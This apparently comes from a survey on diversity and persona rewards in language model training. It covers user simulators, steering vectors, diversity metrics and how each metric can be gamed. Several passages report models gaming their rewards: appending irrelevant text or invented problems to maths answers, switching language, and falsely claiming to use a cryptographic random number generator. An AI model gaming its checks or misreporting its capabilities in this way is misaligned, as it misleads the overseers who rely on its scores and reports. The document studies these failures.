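They identified 13 behaviours in real conversations with chatbots, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned, adding requirements after the chatbot has made progress, and refusing to clarify a request. Their simulator, MIMESIS, plays a customer in a support chat for up to eight turns. In two thirds of the chats, it must show one of these behaviours. In the rest it follows the scenario without any special behaviour, so displaying one all the time is not a winning strategy. A judge scores whether the behaviour appears ($e$), whether it comes at suitable moments ($p$), how natural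 the customer sounds ($n$) and whether the conversation fits the facts of the scenario ($c$):

$$r = \frac{2.0\,e + 1.5\,p + 1.0\,n + 0.5\,c}{5}$$

The reward is halved if the simulator describes the behaviour instead of acting it out, as when a customer announces that they are losing patience. This penalises the kind of restatement that a consistency score does not. If each score runs from 0 to 1, an announcement can earn at most 0.5, while a convincing display at entirely the wrong time earns 0.7. But ignoring the facts of the scenario lowers the reward by only 0.1, and Phan and colleagues warn that a high reward does not guarantee that the customer kept to them.

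On RealUserSim, a benchmark that compares simulated conversations with human ones, the larger version of MIMESIS scored 94.0 and Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6. The gap was wide for pacing (91.2 against 72.5) and for the flow of information (91.3 against 69.5). The strongest models scored almost the same on fit to the persona, with 99.4 for MIMESIS and 99.3 for GPT-5.5. These results come from the whole training recipe, which included people's accounts of what they were thinking during conversations, so they do not isolate the effect of scoring timing.

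### Turning up a trait without training

Activation steering raises the same problem. To build a steering vector, researchers have the model answer questions under instructions that encourage a trait and under instructions that discourage it. They then subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first. While the model writes, they add the resulting vector $v$ to its activations $h$ at a chosen layer:

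$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The steering coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength, much as the guidance strength does for images.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including showing personality traits and imitating pirates and public figures. They tried steering coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for trait expression, coherence and relevance to the question. On average, trait expression rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell steadily and approached zero at the highest coefficients.

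As the coefficient rises toward the peak in the trait score, the trait gets stronger but the text becomes less coherent. Past the peak, the trait weakens and coherence continues to fall. Someone who tunes the coefficient by the trait score alone would stop at the peak, where the text is already less coherent. The most realistic setting may be lower still, because the judge may prefer exaggerated answers to subtle ones, as Bas and Novak note.

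How well steering works also depends on what the model is asked to portray. For personality traits, steering slightly outperformed prompting the same model, with average trait scores of 90.8 and 87.9. For public figures, steering scored only 51.4, against 89.1 for prompting. The researchers suggest that a steering vector can change a model's manner but cannot supply the biographical knowledge needed to play someone like Marie Curie.

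Most characters have more than one trait, but steering vectors interfere with one another. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, studied this with writing styles, such as the use of similes or the voice of a children's book. They tuned each vector separately for the strongest style that kept coherence at 75 out of 100 or above, then applied the vectors in pairs. The table shows the average change in trait expression compared with steering for one style at a time, and the coherence of the result.

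| How the two vectors were combined | Qwen2.5-7B: trait change | Coherence | Llama3.1-8B: trait change | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added after removing their overlap | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Applied at different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Averaged at their tuned strengths | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Scaled to equal length and averaged, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
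| Scaled to equal length and averaged, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Averaging two tuned vectors weakens each one, which explains part of the loss in the third row. But both the styles and the coherence also suffered when the vectors were applied at different layers, where they kept their full tuned strength. The equal-length methods kept the text coherent, but one style often dominated the other. When Subbiah and colleagues ran a further test with up to four vectors, trait expression fell with each one they added.

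### When another reward weakens the persona

A model can also get worse at staying in character when the reward doesn't measure this. In *PerMix-RLVR*, Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school maths problems with a reward for correct answers. Its score for persona consistency on PersonaGym, a role-playing test, fell from 3.19 to 3.06.

Their explanation uses the tilted optimum from earlier. Suppose the model can answer problem $x$ in various styles $s$, and that $\mu(s, x)$ is the chance that an answer in style $s$ is correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the best policy uses each style with probability

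$$\pi^*(s \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x)\left[1 + (e^{1/\beta} - 1)\,\mu(s, x)\right].$$

Suppose the model uses a textbook style and a childlike style equally often, and gets 80% of answers right in the first and 20% in the second. At $\beta = 1/2$, the best policy uses the textbook style about 73% of the time. Although the reward does not depend directly on style, optimising it reduces the use of any persona that makes mistakes more likely.

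This effect is not peculiar to reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same problems lowered the persona score further, to 2.53.

Oh and colleagues then added a randomly chosen persona to the prompt for each maths problem, still rewarding only correct answers. Persona consistency rose to 3.41, and average accuracy on the maths problems was 86.4%, compared with 86.1% after the standard training. With a persona in the prompt, the KL penalty compares the model with a reference model given the same persona, so it discourages the model from dropping the character. That could explain a smaller loss of consistency, but not why the score ended above the original model's, since the formula still favours whichever styles produce the most correct answers.

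## How diversity is scored and how each score can be raised cheaply

Researchers detect the losses of variety described so far by scoring whole sets of outputs. They count distinct outputs, measure how far apart the outputs' embeddings lie, or check how much of a collection of real examples the outputs cover. All of these scores can rise without the model producing anything more that a person would value.

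### Unique and novel items

Chemists use generative models to propose molecules that might become drugs or materials. Two common scores check whether the proposals repeat one another or the training data:

$$\text{uniqueness} = \frac{\text{distinct valid items}}{\text{valid items}} \qquad \text{novelty} = \frac{\text{valid items absent from the training data}}{\text{valid items}}$$

Novelty and uniqueness scores check only for exact matches, so the easiest way to raise them is to change one detail of a known molecule. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with a deliberately trivial program called AddCarbon, which picks a molecule from the training data, inserts one carbon atom at a random position and keeps the result if it is valid and new. *Graph Diffusion Transformers for Multi-Conditional Molecular Generation*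 (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that AddCarbon scored 99.94% for novelty and 99.86% for uniqueness, although its molecules have no practical use.

These scores come from *GuacaMol* (2018), a benchmark that also measures realism in two ways. One compares the molecules' chemical properties with those of the training data, and the other compares embeddings from a neural network. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the AddCarbon study, gives the following results, where 1 is the best possible score:

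| Generator | Uniqueness | Novelty | Realism of properties | Realism of embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of training molecules | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.929 |
| AddCarbon | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.871 |
| LSTM (a neural network) | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.991 | 0.913 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.863 |
| Graph tree search | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.522 | 0.015 |

A model that copies molecules from its training set gets no credit for novelty, but it gets full credit if it adds a single atom to each copy. Realism scores don't detect this change, because a molecule that differs from a real one by one atom still looks realistic.

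Random output can also score well. *Adversarial Learned Molecular Graph Inference and Generation* (2019) tested a generator of random molecular graphs, which ranked third for uniqueness, at 60.9%, and beat two trained models on novelty. The paper divided by the total number of outputs. The usual formula divides by only the valid ones, which makes a high score even easier to get. Under that formula, a model that produces 1,000 molecules, of which only ten are valid, scores 100% for novelty if all ten are new.

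Some chemists now give these scores a smaller role. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models*, cite AddCarbon and treat novelty and uniqueness as sanity checks against memorised or duplicated molecules. They report both scores in an appendix and judge models mainly by whether the molecules have the requested properties. Another generator, FREED, scored a perfect 1.00 for both novelty and uniqueness, but its average error on gas permeability was 0.78. Their own model had an error of 0.43, with 0.94 for novelty and 0.85 for uniqueness. Low scores are still informative, since a third model's uniqueness of 0.29 means that most of its valid molecules were duplicates.

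Small edits can be useful when a selection step keeps the good ones. Genetic algorithms repeatedly modify known molecules at random. In *Genetic algorithms are strong baselines for molecule generation*, Tripp and Hernández-Lobato (2023) found that these algorithms outperform many complicated machine learning methods. They propose that peer reviewers require new methods to show a clear advantage over genetic algorithms.

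### Distances, determinants and the Vendi score

Embeddings make it possible to measure how different two outputs are, instead of only whether they match. Let $e_1, \dots, e_n$ be the embeddings of $n$ outputs, each scaled to length 1. The cosine distance between two of them is $d_{ij} = 1 - e_i \cdot e_j$. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and 2 if they are opposite. The simplest scores take the average or the minimum over all pairs:

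$$D_{\text{avg}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d_{ij} \qquad D_{\text{min}} = \min_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

Other scores use the whole matrix of similarities $L$, with entries $L_{ij} = e_i \cdot e_j$. Chen and colleagues use its determinant, while the Vendi score uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $L/n$:

$$D_{\text{det}} = \det(L) \qquad D_{\text{Vendi}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

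The determinant is the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the embeddings. With two outputs, it equals $1 - L_{12}^2$, which shrinks to zero as the outputs become alike. The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different outputs and ranges from 1 to $n$.

These scores can disagree even about four vectors:

| Arrangement of four unit vectors | Average distance | Minimum distance | Determinant | Vendi score |
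|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two pairs of copies, at right angles | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Two pairs of copies, at opposite poles | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corners of a regular tetrahedron | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 | 3 |
| Four orthogonal vectors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

When the copies are at opposite poles, two of the six pairs have a distance of 0 and four have a distance of 2, so the average is 8/6, or 1.33. Four orthogonal vectors average only 1. Average distance therefore prefers two clusters to four unrelated outputs. A little algebra shows why:

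$$D_{\text{avg}} = \frac{n}{n-1}\big(1 - \|\bar{e}\|^2\big)$$

Here $\bar{e}$ is the average of the embeddings. The score depends only on the length of that average, so any set whose embeddings average to zero gets the maximum. The easiest way to raise the score is to alternate between two opposite extremes.

The clusters don't have to be exact opposites to raise the average distance. If four cities are all 0.4 apart, recommending each once gives an average distance of 0.4. If two other cities are 0.7 apart, recommending each of them twice gives 0.47. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on average distance, two cities came to dominate its recommendations.

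Minimum distance prevents this, since a single repeated output reduces it to zero. But it depends only on the two most similar outputs, so the easiest way to raise it is to add something irrelevant to one of them.

The determinant is zero whenever one embedding is a linear combination of the others. This exposes clusters, but it also means that two answers with opposite embeddings score zero, as if they were copies. The tetrahedron also scores zero, although its corners are well separated, because four vectors in three dimensions can't be linearly independent. The Vendi score penalises the tetrahedron less, but it also counts two opposite embeddings as one output.

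Training usually uses the logarithm of the determinant, which falls without limit as the determinant approaches zero. Chen and colleagues therefore add 1 to each diagonal entry of the matrix. The determinant is then 5 for the opposite poles, about 12.7 for the tetrahedron and 16 for the orthogonal vectors.

None of these changes stops a model from raising its score with nonsense. Suppose a user asks for a city to visit, and the model replies with a parking notice, a line of computer code, half a soup recipe and a string of random letters. If the four embeddings are orthogonal, the determinant is 1, the highest value possible for vectors of length 1, and the Vendi score is 4. Going off topic in a new direction each time is therefore the easiest way to raise either score.

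### Comparing the outputs with real examples

A collection of real examples provides a way to distinguish useful variety from nonsense. Researchers usually measure two things: fidelity, which is how realistic the outputs are, and diversity, which here means how much of the real variety they cover. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the embeddings of real examples and $y_1, \dots, y_M$ those of generated ones. Around each point, draw a sphere $B$ that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same collection. Precision, a fidelity score, is the share of generated points inside at least one real point's sphere. Recall, a diversity score, reverses the roles:

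$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[x_i \in \bigcup_j B(y_j)\Big]$$

An outlier's nearest neighbours are far away, so its sphere is very large. Suppose the real examples lie at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a line, the model generates one output at −20 and one at 20, and $k = 1$. Each generated point's sphere has a radius of 40, so each covers every real example. Recall is 100%, although neither output resembles anything real. The easiest way to raise recall is therefore to generate a few scattered outliers.

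Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, designed two replacements, density for fidelity and coverage for diversity. Both draw spheres only around real examples, which contain fewer outliers:

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[y_j \in B(x_i)\big] \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } y_j \in B(x_i)\big]$$

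Density counts how many real spheres contain each output, so an output that falls only in the large sphere of one real outlier adds little to the score. Coverage is the share of real examples whose sphere contains at least one output. In the example on the line, the real spheres have a radius of 1 and contain no outputs, so coverage is zero.

Naeem and colleagues tested this on generated faces and bedrooms. They set aside the most isolated images, which often looked distorted, then gradually added them back. Recall rose by more than 11% for the faces and 15% for the bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%. Coverage was also better at detecting lost variety. As they increased the share of zeros in a set of handwritten digits, coverage fell steadily, but recall barely changed until the share passed 90%.

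Coverage has weaknesses of its own. If the model reproduces the real distribution perfectly, the expected coverage is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{coverage}] = 1 - \frac{(N-1)\cdots(N-k)}{(M+N-1)\cdots(M+N-k)}.$$

With $k = 5$ and large samples of equal size, this is about 0.969. If half the outputs are nonsense, far from every real example, the good half still gives a coverage of about 0.87, and generating twice as many outputs brings it back to 0.969. A model that copies the reference examples has a coverage of 1. The easiest ways to raise coverage are therefore to generate more outputs or to memorise the reference data.

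The nonsense would show up in the density score, which falls by half when half the outputs lie outside every sphere. But density can exceed 1, and a model can raise it by repeatedly producing outputs where real examples are most crowded. It therefore makes sense to read the two scores together.

Developers can also measure coverage of a target they choose themselves, such as a range of personality traits or a set of demographic groups.

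### Testing the scores on known failures

In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) argue that all current fidelity and diversity scores are flawed. They tested six of each on artificial data for which they knew how a good score should behave.

In the simplest check, the real and generated data each consist of 1,000 points from a normal distribution. The generated distribution starts far to one side of the real one, moves until the two coincide, then continues to the far side. A good score should rise and then fall as this happens. To pass the "purpose" criterion, the score must roughly follow this pattern, with a difference of at least 0.2 between the middle and the ends. To pass the "bounds" criterion, it must also be within 0.05 of 0 at the ends and within 0.05 of 1 in the middle. A program checks these rules in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions, and the score has to pass in all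 three.

Other checks add an outlier, remove nine of ten clusters or change the sample size. The table gives the number of passes for three of the six pairs. The probabilistic versions of precision and recall replace the yes-or-no test of whether a point lies in a sphere with an estimated probability.

| Score | Measures | Purpose checks passed (of 14) | Bounds checks passed (of 13) | Outlier check: purpose | Outlier check: bounds |
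|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Fidelity | 8 | 2 | Fail | Fail |
| Density | Fidelity | 8 | 8 | Pass | Fail |
| Probabilistic precision | Fidelity | 9 | 2 | Pass | Fail |
| Recall | Diversity | 5 | 4 | Fail | Fail |
| Coverage | Diversity | 5 | 7 | Pass | Pass |
| Probabilistic recall | Diversity | 7 | 2 | Pass | Fail |

Coverage fixes the outlier problem in this test. Density only partly fixes it, because its curve has the right shape but not the expected values. None of the 12 scores passed more than 9 of the 14 purpose checks.

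All six diversity scores failed the purpose check for a model that blurs two separate clusters into a single wide cluster. All twelve scores failed when the real and generated data differed completely in one dimension but matched in many others, because the matching dimensions masked the difference. A simulated population could therefore be badly wrong about one trait and still score well if most of its other traits were right.

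Absolute values are also hard to interpret. In some high-dimensional tests, density reached about 200, although identical distributions scored about 1. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the scores can show whether a model is good in absolute terms. To compare models, they recommend choosing a score that passes the checks relevant to the task and testing whether the result changes with dataset size.

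They also answer three objections. The first is that artificial data is too simple to represent real use. They reply that simple data isolates one fault at a time, and that a score that fails on many easy cases is unlikely to work on harder ones. The second is that some checks may be irrelevant or badly designed. They reply that every score failed so many checks that no score would be acceptable even if a few checks were removed. The third is that a score can be useful without being perfect. They agree, but argue that users need to know which faults a score misses, because even one of those faults in the data can make the result meaningless.

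The reply about irrelevant checks is a convincing argument against trusting any score everywhere. It is weaker against a particular use, because someone who only needs to detect missing clusters can reasonably ignore a score's failure to distinguish whole numbers from decimals. The pass rules are strict, since a score that fails in one of three dimensions fails the check. But the tests are also lenient, because nobody optimised the data to fool the scores. For example, coverage passes the outlier check, but a model can still raise it by copying.

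### Words, meaning and quality

Diversity scores for text depend on which differences they count, and lexical measures count differences in wording. A common one, distinct-$n$, divides the number of different $n$-word sequences by the total number of such sequences. Replacing words with synonyms raises it without adding any ideas, and random words raise it further.

Researchers usually estimate semantic diversity, or variation in meaning, from distances between embeddings. Replacing words with synonyms should have little effect on the score, but changes of subject and incoherent text can raise it.

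Quality-conditioned diversity applies a quality gate, so only acceptable outputs count. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measured it with 108 open-ended programming tasks. The prompt describes the input but leaves the model to decide what to compute. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something for every test input, and two valid programs have the same meaning if they return the same results. For $K$ programs, the score is

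$$D_{\text{effective}} = \frac{\text{number of different behaviours among valid programs}}{K}.$$

The choice of score changed which model looked most diverse. The base version of Llama 3.1 ranked first by cosine distance, although very few of its programs were valid. Models trained on human preferences had higher effective diversity. Their valid programs were less varied than those of other models, but they produced so many more that the total variety was greater.

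This score is also easy to maximise. One program can return 1 for every input, the next can return 2, and so on. All of them are valid and no two behave alike, so the score is perfect.

Shypula and colleagues also define a pairwise version of the score, which is less sensitive to the number of programs. It counts a valid program and an invalid one as different. Ten identical valid programs score 0, but replacing five with programs that crash makes 25 of the 45 pairs differ and raises the score to 0.56. Their version for stories avoids this by multiplying the difference between two stories by the quality of each, so a pair that includes a worthless story adds nothing to the score.

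Other tasks have no test inputs to show whether two answers mean the same thing. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, count two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are therefore equivalent. The researchers trained a classifier on 1,000 labelled pairs, and it agreed with people on 79% of 100 new pairs. Their first score is the number of distinct groups into which the classifier sorts a model's answers. Their second score also includes quality:

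$$\text{utility} = \frac{n_1 u_1 + p\,n_2 u_2 + p^2 n_3 u_3 + \dots + p^{k-1} n_k u_k}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{k-1}}$$

Here $n_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one, and $u_i$ is the answer's quality on a scale from 1 to 10, estimated by a reward model. The assumed chance that the user asks for another answer after each one is $p = 0.8$. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.24 out of 10.

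Of the 20 models tested, Llama-3.2-1B gave the most distinct answers, averaging 6.74 out of ten, but its utility was only 2.81. Gemma-2-2B gave 5.66 distinct answers and had the highest utility, at 4.63. Ranking the models only by distinct answers would therefore put Llama-3.2-1B first, despite its lower utility. Utility is harder to raise with nonsense, but a model can still raise it by exploiting the classifier's mistakes or giving answers that the reward model scores too highly.

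### How length distorts the scores

Length affects most diversity scores, though not all in the same direction. Long texts almost automatically count as unique because they allow trivial variation that a one-word answer does not. For example, a story with ten words that each have one interchangeable synonym has 1,024 versions, and an exact-match test counts all of them as unique.

Distinct-$n$ has the opposite bias and favours short texts. A ten-word reply may repeat no words, but a 1,000-word essay has to reuse common ones, so its ratio of different words to total words is lower even if it contains more ideas. Counting different words without dividing by the total favours the essay instead. Shypula and colleagues use a corrected version that compares the count with the number expected for a text of that length.

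The effect of extra text on an embedding-based score depends on what the text contains. Suppose, for simplicity, that an answer's embedding is the sum of the embeddings of its parts, scaled back to length 1. If two identical answers each gain an unrelated ending with the same weight as the answer, the distance between them rises from 0 to 0.5. This is how padding could help the maths model that added irrelevant text to its solutions. But if two unrelated answers gain the same polite introduction, again with the same weight as the answer, the distance between them falls from 1 to 0.5. A chatbot that begins every reply with a standard introduction can therefore look less varied than it is.

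Zhang and colleagues include length among the superficial differences that should not count as diversity. Researchers can reduce its effect on diversity scores by comparing outputs of similar length or cutting them all to the same number of words. But cutting removes differences that appear late, such as alternative endings to a story.

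## Diversity rewards in language model training

Ordinary post-training teaches a language model to give answers that people or automatic judges rate highly, but it tends to narrow the range of its answers. Developers add diversity scores to the training reward to counter this. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on chat prompts using GRPO and a reward model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o compares a model's replies with those of a fixed baseline model, rose from 31.9% to 48.7%. But the average number of different answers it gave to a NoveltyBench prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08.

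This is an obvious problem for creative work, since someone who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones. It can also hold back training. If all eight attempts at a maths problem fail, they get equal scores and GRPO learns nothing from them. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, eight independent attempts have a 57% chance of including a correct one, compared with 10% for eight copies of the same attempt. Li and colleagues saw signs of narrowing on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. GRPO raised Qwen3-14B-Base's accuracy on a single attempt from 41.3% to 51.8%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts fell from 73.8% to 71.6%.

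Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the narrowing comes from maximising the average reward, even with perfect exploration. In an idealised model of training, the probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ of two answers change according to

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where $a$ is an answer's advantage, its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model recommends Tokyo 50% of the time and Hanoi 30% of the time, and writes gibberish otherwise. Both cities earn 1 point and gibberish earns nothing, so the average is 0.8 and both cities have an advantage of 0.2. The right-hand side is then 0.10 − 0.06, so Tokyo gains on Hanoi although the two answers are equally good. The effect weakens as the gibberish becomes rarer.

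When training includes a KL penalty, the optimum keeps the reference model's proportions among equally rewarded answers, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling the collapse inevitable. But many developers use a weak penalty or none. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the answer's share of the group, so that common answers receive smaller rewards. In a grid task with four equally good regions, GRPO settled mostly on one, while the rescaled version covered all four. The rescaling requires a program that can recognise when two outputs are the same, which is easy on a grid but much harder for free text, so methods for text usually rely on a measure of how different the outputs are.

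### A bonus for the volume of a group

Chen and colleagues built their method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), on the determinant score from the previous section. The model writes several answers to a prompt, usually four, and each answer earns

$$r_i + \alpha \ln \frac{\det(L + I)}{\det(L_{-i} + I)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the quality reward, $L$ is the matrix of similarities between the answers' embeddings, $L_{-i}$ is the same matrix without answer $i$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. The logarithm is DQO's form of leave-one-out credit. If three answers are identical and the fourth is unrelated to them, the fourth gets a bonus of $0.69\alpha$ and each copy gets $0.29\alpha$. If all four are identical, each gets $0.22\alpha$.

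The quality reward and the diversity bonus are added, so an answer can make up for poor quality by being different. Reducing the weight of the identity matrix in the bonus formula from 1 to 0.1 strengthens this effect, increasing the difference in bonus between an unrelated answer and one of four copies from $0.47\alpha$ to $2.1\alpha$. When Chen and colleagues made this change on an instruction-following task, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.69 to 0.96, but the average quality score fell by almost half.

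They also tested the choice of diversity measure by training a model to recommend a city to visit, with a reason. They then sampled 100 recommendations from each version:

| Training reward | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Quality and average pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| Quality and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven other cities once each |

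With pairwise distance, two cities made up 85% of the recommendations, as we would expect, because two well-separated clusters are enough to score well. With the determinant, the recommendations covered 11 cities, but the top three still made up 86% of recommendations.

### Text after the answer

Even with the determinant, Chen and colleagues found padding on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when the quality reward checked only the final answer. In one example, the model worked out that a girl had 110 coins, then wrote a multiple-choice question about the sum of the powers of 5 and started solving it.

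The researchers tried to stop this by multiplying the diversity bonus by the similarity between the prompt and the response, so that only relevant text would count. The model then added text that was superficially relevant. For example, after calculating the length of Bobby's lunch breaks, it made up and solved a problem about walking Bobby's dog.

Replacing the answer check with a reward model that scores the whole response worked, because irrelevant text then lowers the quality reward. With this change, DQO raised the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts from 87.9% to 91.2%, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed about the same (76.8% without the bonus and 76.3% with it). However, a reward model is itself a proxy, and training can exploit its mistakes, whereas a check of the final answer covers only that answer but is almost always accurate.

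### Which answers should get the bonus

A simpler safeguard is to give the bonus only to correct answers. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares this with other rules. Its method, DIVER, uses GRPO to train a model on maths problems, with eight attempts per problem and 1 point for a correct final answer. One version of the bonus measures how little an attempt's wording overlaps with that of the others. Another measures the share of an attempt's formulas that appear in no other attempt.

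When the bonus went to all attempts, or only to incorrect ones, accuracy on test problems fell sharply and responses became much longer. Adding a length penalty to the version that rewarded all attempts stopped the growth in length, but accuracy remained poor. Giving the bonus only to correct attempts avoided both problems.

The size of this damage is surprising, because under DIVER's standard settings the bonus is at most 0.065 points, far too little for a wrong answer to outscore a right one. The damage probably occurs because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences in score. If all eight attempts are wrong, only the bonus separates their scores, so the model trains only for diversity on the hardest problems. A length penalty removes one way for answers to differ, but wrong answers can still earn large advantages by differing in other ways.

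Hu and colleagues also present a proof that their bonus cannot change which policy is best. The proof treats the bonus as a series of changes in diversity, one per token, most of which cancel out. But the diversity of the finished response does not cancel, so two equally correct responses can still earn different total rewards. The protection must therefore come from the correctness rule and the small size of the bonus.

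### Grouping answers by meaning

Li and colleagues changed the measure of diversity in their method, DARLING, which uses a classifier like NoveltyBench's to predict whether two answers mean the same thing. For chat, they trained the classifier on the same human judgments as NoveltyBench's, and its labels matched people's on 78% of new pairs. For maths, they trained it to detect whether two solutions use different strategies, using labels from a larger language model.

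An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it in meaning. Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them make the same pun on the word "bug". Those two each score 2/3 and the others score 1. DARLING multiplies this number, after normalisation, by the quality reward:

$$r_{\text{DARLING}} = r_{\text{quality}} \times \text{diversity}$$

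A wrong maths answer has a quality reward of 0, so it earns nothing however unusual it is.

In the chat experiment, DARLING preserved the variety that GRPO removed. After DARLING training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave 5.49 different answers per NoveltyBench prompt, compared with 5.28 before training and 2.08 after GRPO. For a 70-billion-parameter version, the number rose from 2.95 to 4.26.

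To test whether the classifier was necessary, Li and colleagues replaced it with a count of the four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. They still multiplied the result by correctness. On competition maths, the model's average accuracy fell to 22.5%, slightly below the 23.4% that GRPO reached without a diversity reward. The model again added text after its answers, including comments on how hard the problem had been and what it had learned, and sometimes switched to another language.

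The multiplication ensures that only correct answers benefit, but it doesn't constrain the rest of a correct response. This allowed the successful hacks, in which the model added text that raised the diversity score and that the quality test did not examine. Developers can close this gap by changing either the quality test or the diversity measure. Chen and colleagues extended the quality test to the whole response, while Li and colleagues used a diversity measure that should ignore comments after a solution, because they don't change its strategy. DIVER left the gap open because it checks only the final answer, but its bonus was small, so the model may have gained little by exploiting it.

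A reward model that scores the whole response can still fail to penalise some faults. When Li and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter model to pick a number from 1 to 100, it picked 53 all four times before training. After training with DARLING, it picked 53, 73, 67 and 53, and three of the four replies claimed that the number came from a cryptographically strong random number generator, which a language model that is only writing text doesn't have. The false claims may come from the quality reward rather than the diversity reward, since an explanation can make an answer look better to a scorer that can't check it.

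### A quality gate with penalties

*Forty Shades of Blue* uses both a quality gate and explicit penalties for known hacks. In the method that *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces, called MoDA, the model answers each prompt six times under the instructions "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The roles have no descriptions, and the model learns to make them differ. Users who want a single answer can leave the role out. Each response earns

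$$r_i = \lambda_q\, r_{\text{qual}} + \lambda_d\, g_i\, d_i + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{lang}} + r_{\text{fmt}}.$$

The first term rewards quality, as scored by a reward model. In the second term, $d_i$ is the distance to the most similar of the other five responses. GARDO uses the same nearest-neighbour rule for images. The gate $g_i$ is 1 if the response meets a quality threshold and 0 otherwise. The last three terms penalise excessive length, use of the wrong language and faulty formatting, such as mentioning the role.

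The threshold varies between prompts, because some are harder to answer well than others. Before training, the original model answers each prompt five times, and the reward model scores the answers. The threshold is

$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar{s}),$$

where $s_{\min}$, $s_{\max}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the lowest, highest and average scores. If the scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the threshold is 3. An answer somewhat worse than the original model's average can therefore pass. The quality term still rewards improvement, but it levels off once a response is well above the threshold.

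Tests on Qwen3-8B show how much the gate matters. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, including maths, general knowledge and instruction following, with and without a role in the prompt. Diversity is the average cosine distance between answers to open-ended prompts.

| Training reward | Accuracy without a role | Accuracy with roles | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, roles in the prompt only | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
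| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Quality + diversity, weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality + diversity, weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Quality + diversity, weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| MoDA, with the gate | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

Without a gate, raising the diversity weight from 1 to 10 destroyed the model's accuracy when it used roles, and its answers became almost as far apart as unrelated texts. This damage would have been easy to miss in an ordinary evaluation, because accuracy without a role barely changed. MoDA avoided the damage even with a weight of 100.

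In the main experiment, MoDA raised diversity on the open-ended prompts from 0.132 to 0.482. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model gave 40 different shades, up from about 18 before training.

The gate did not always protect quality. When Qwen3-8B could reason before answering, diversity on NoveltyBench rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but the benchmark's utility score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Utility should rise with useful variety, so the fall suggests that many of the new answers were poor or meant the same thing despite having distant embeddings.

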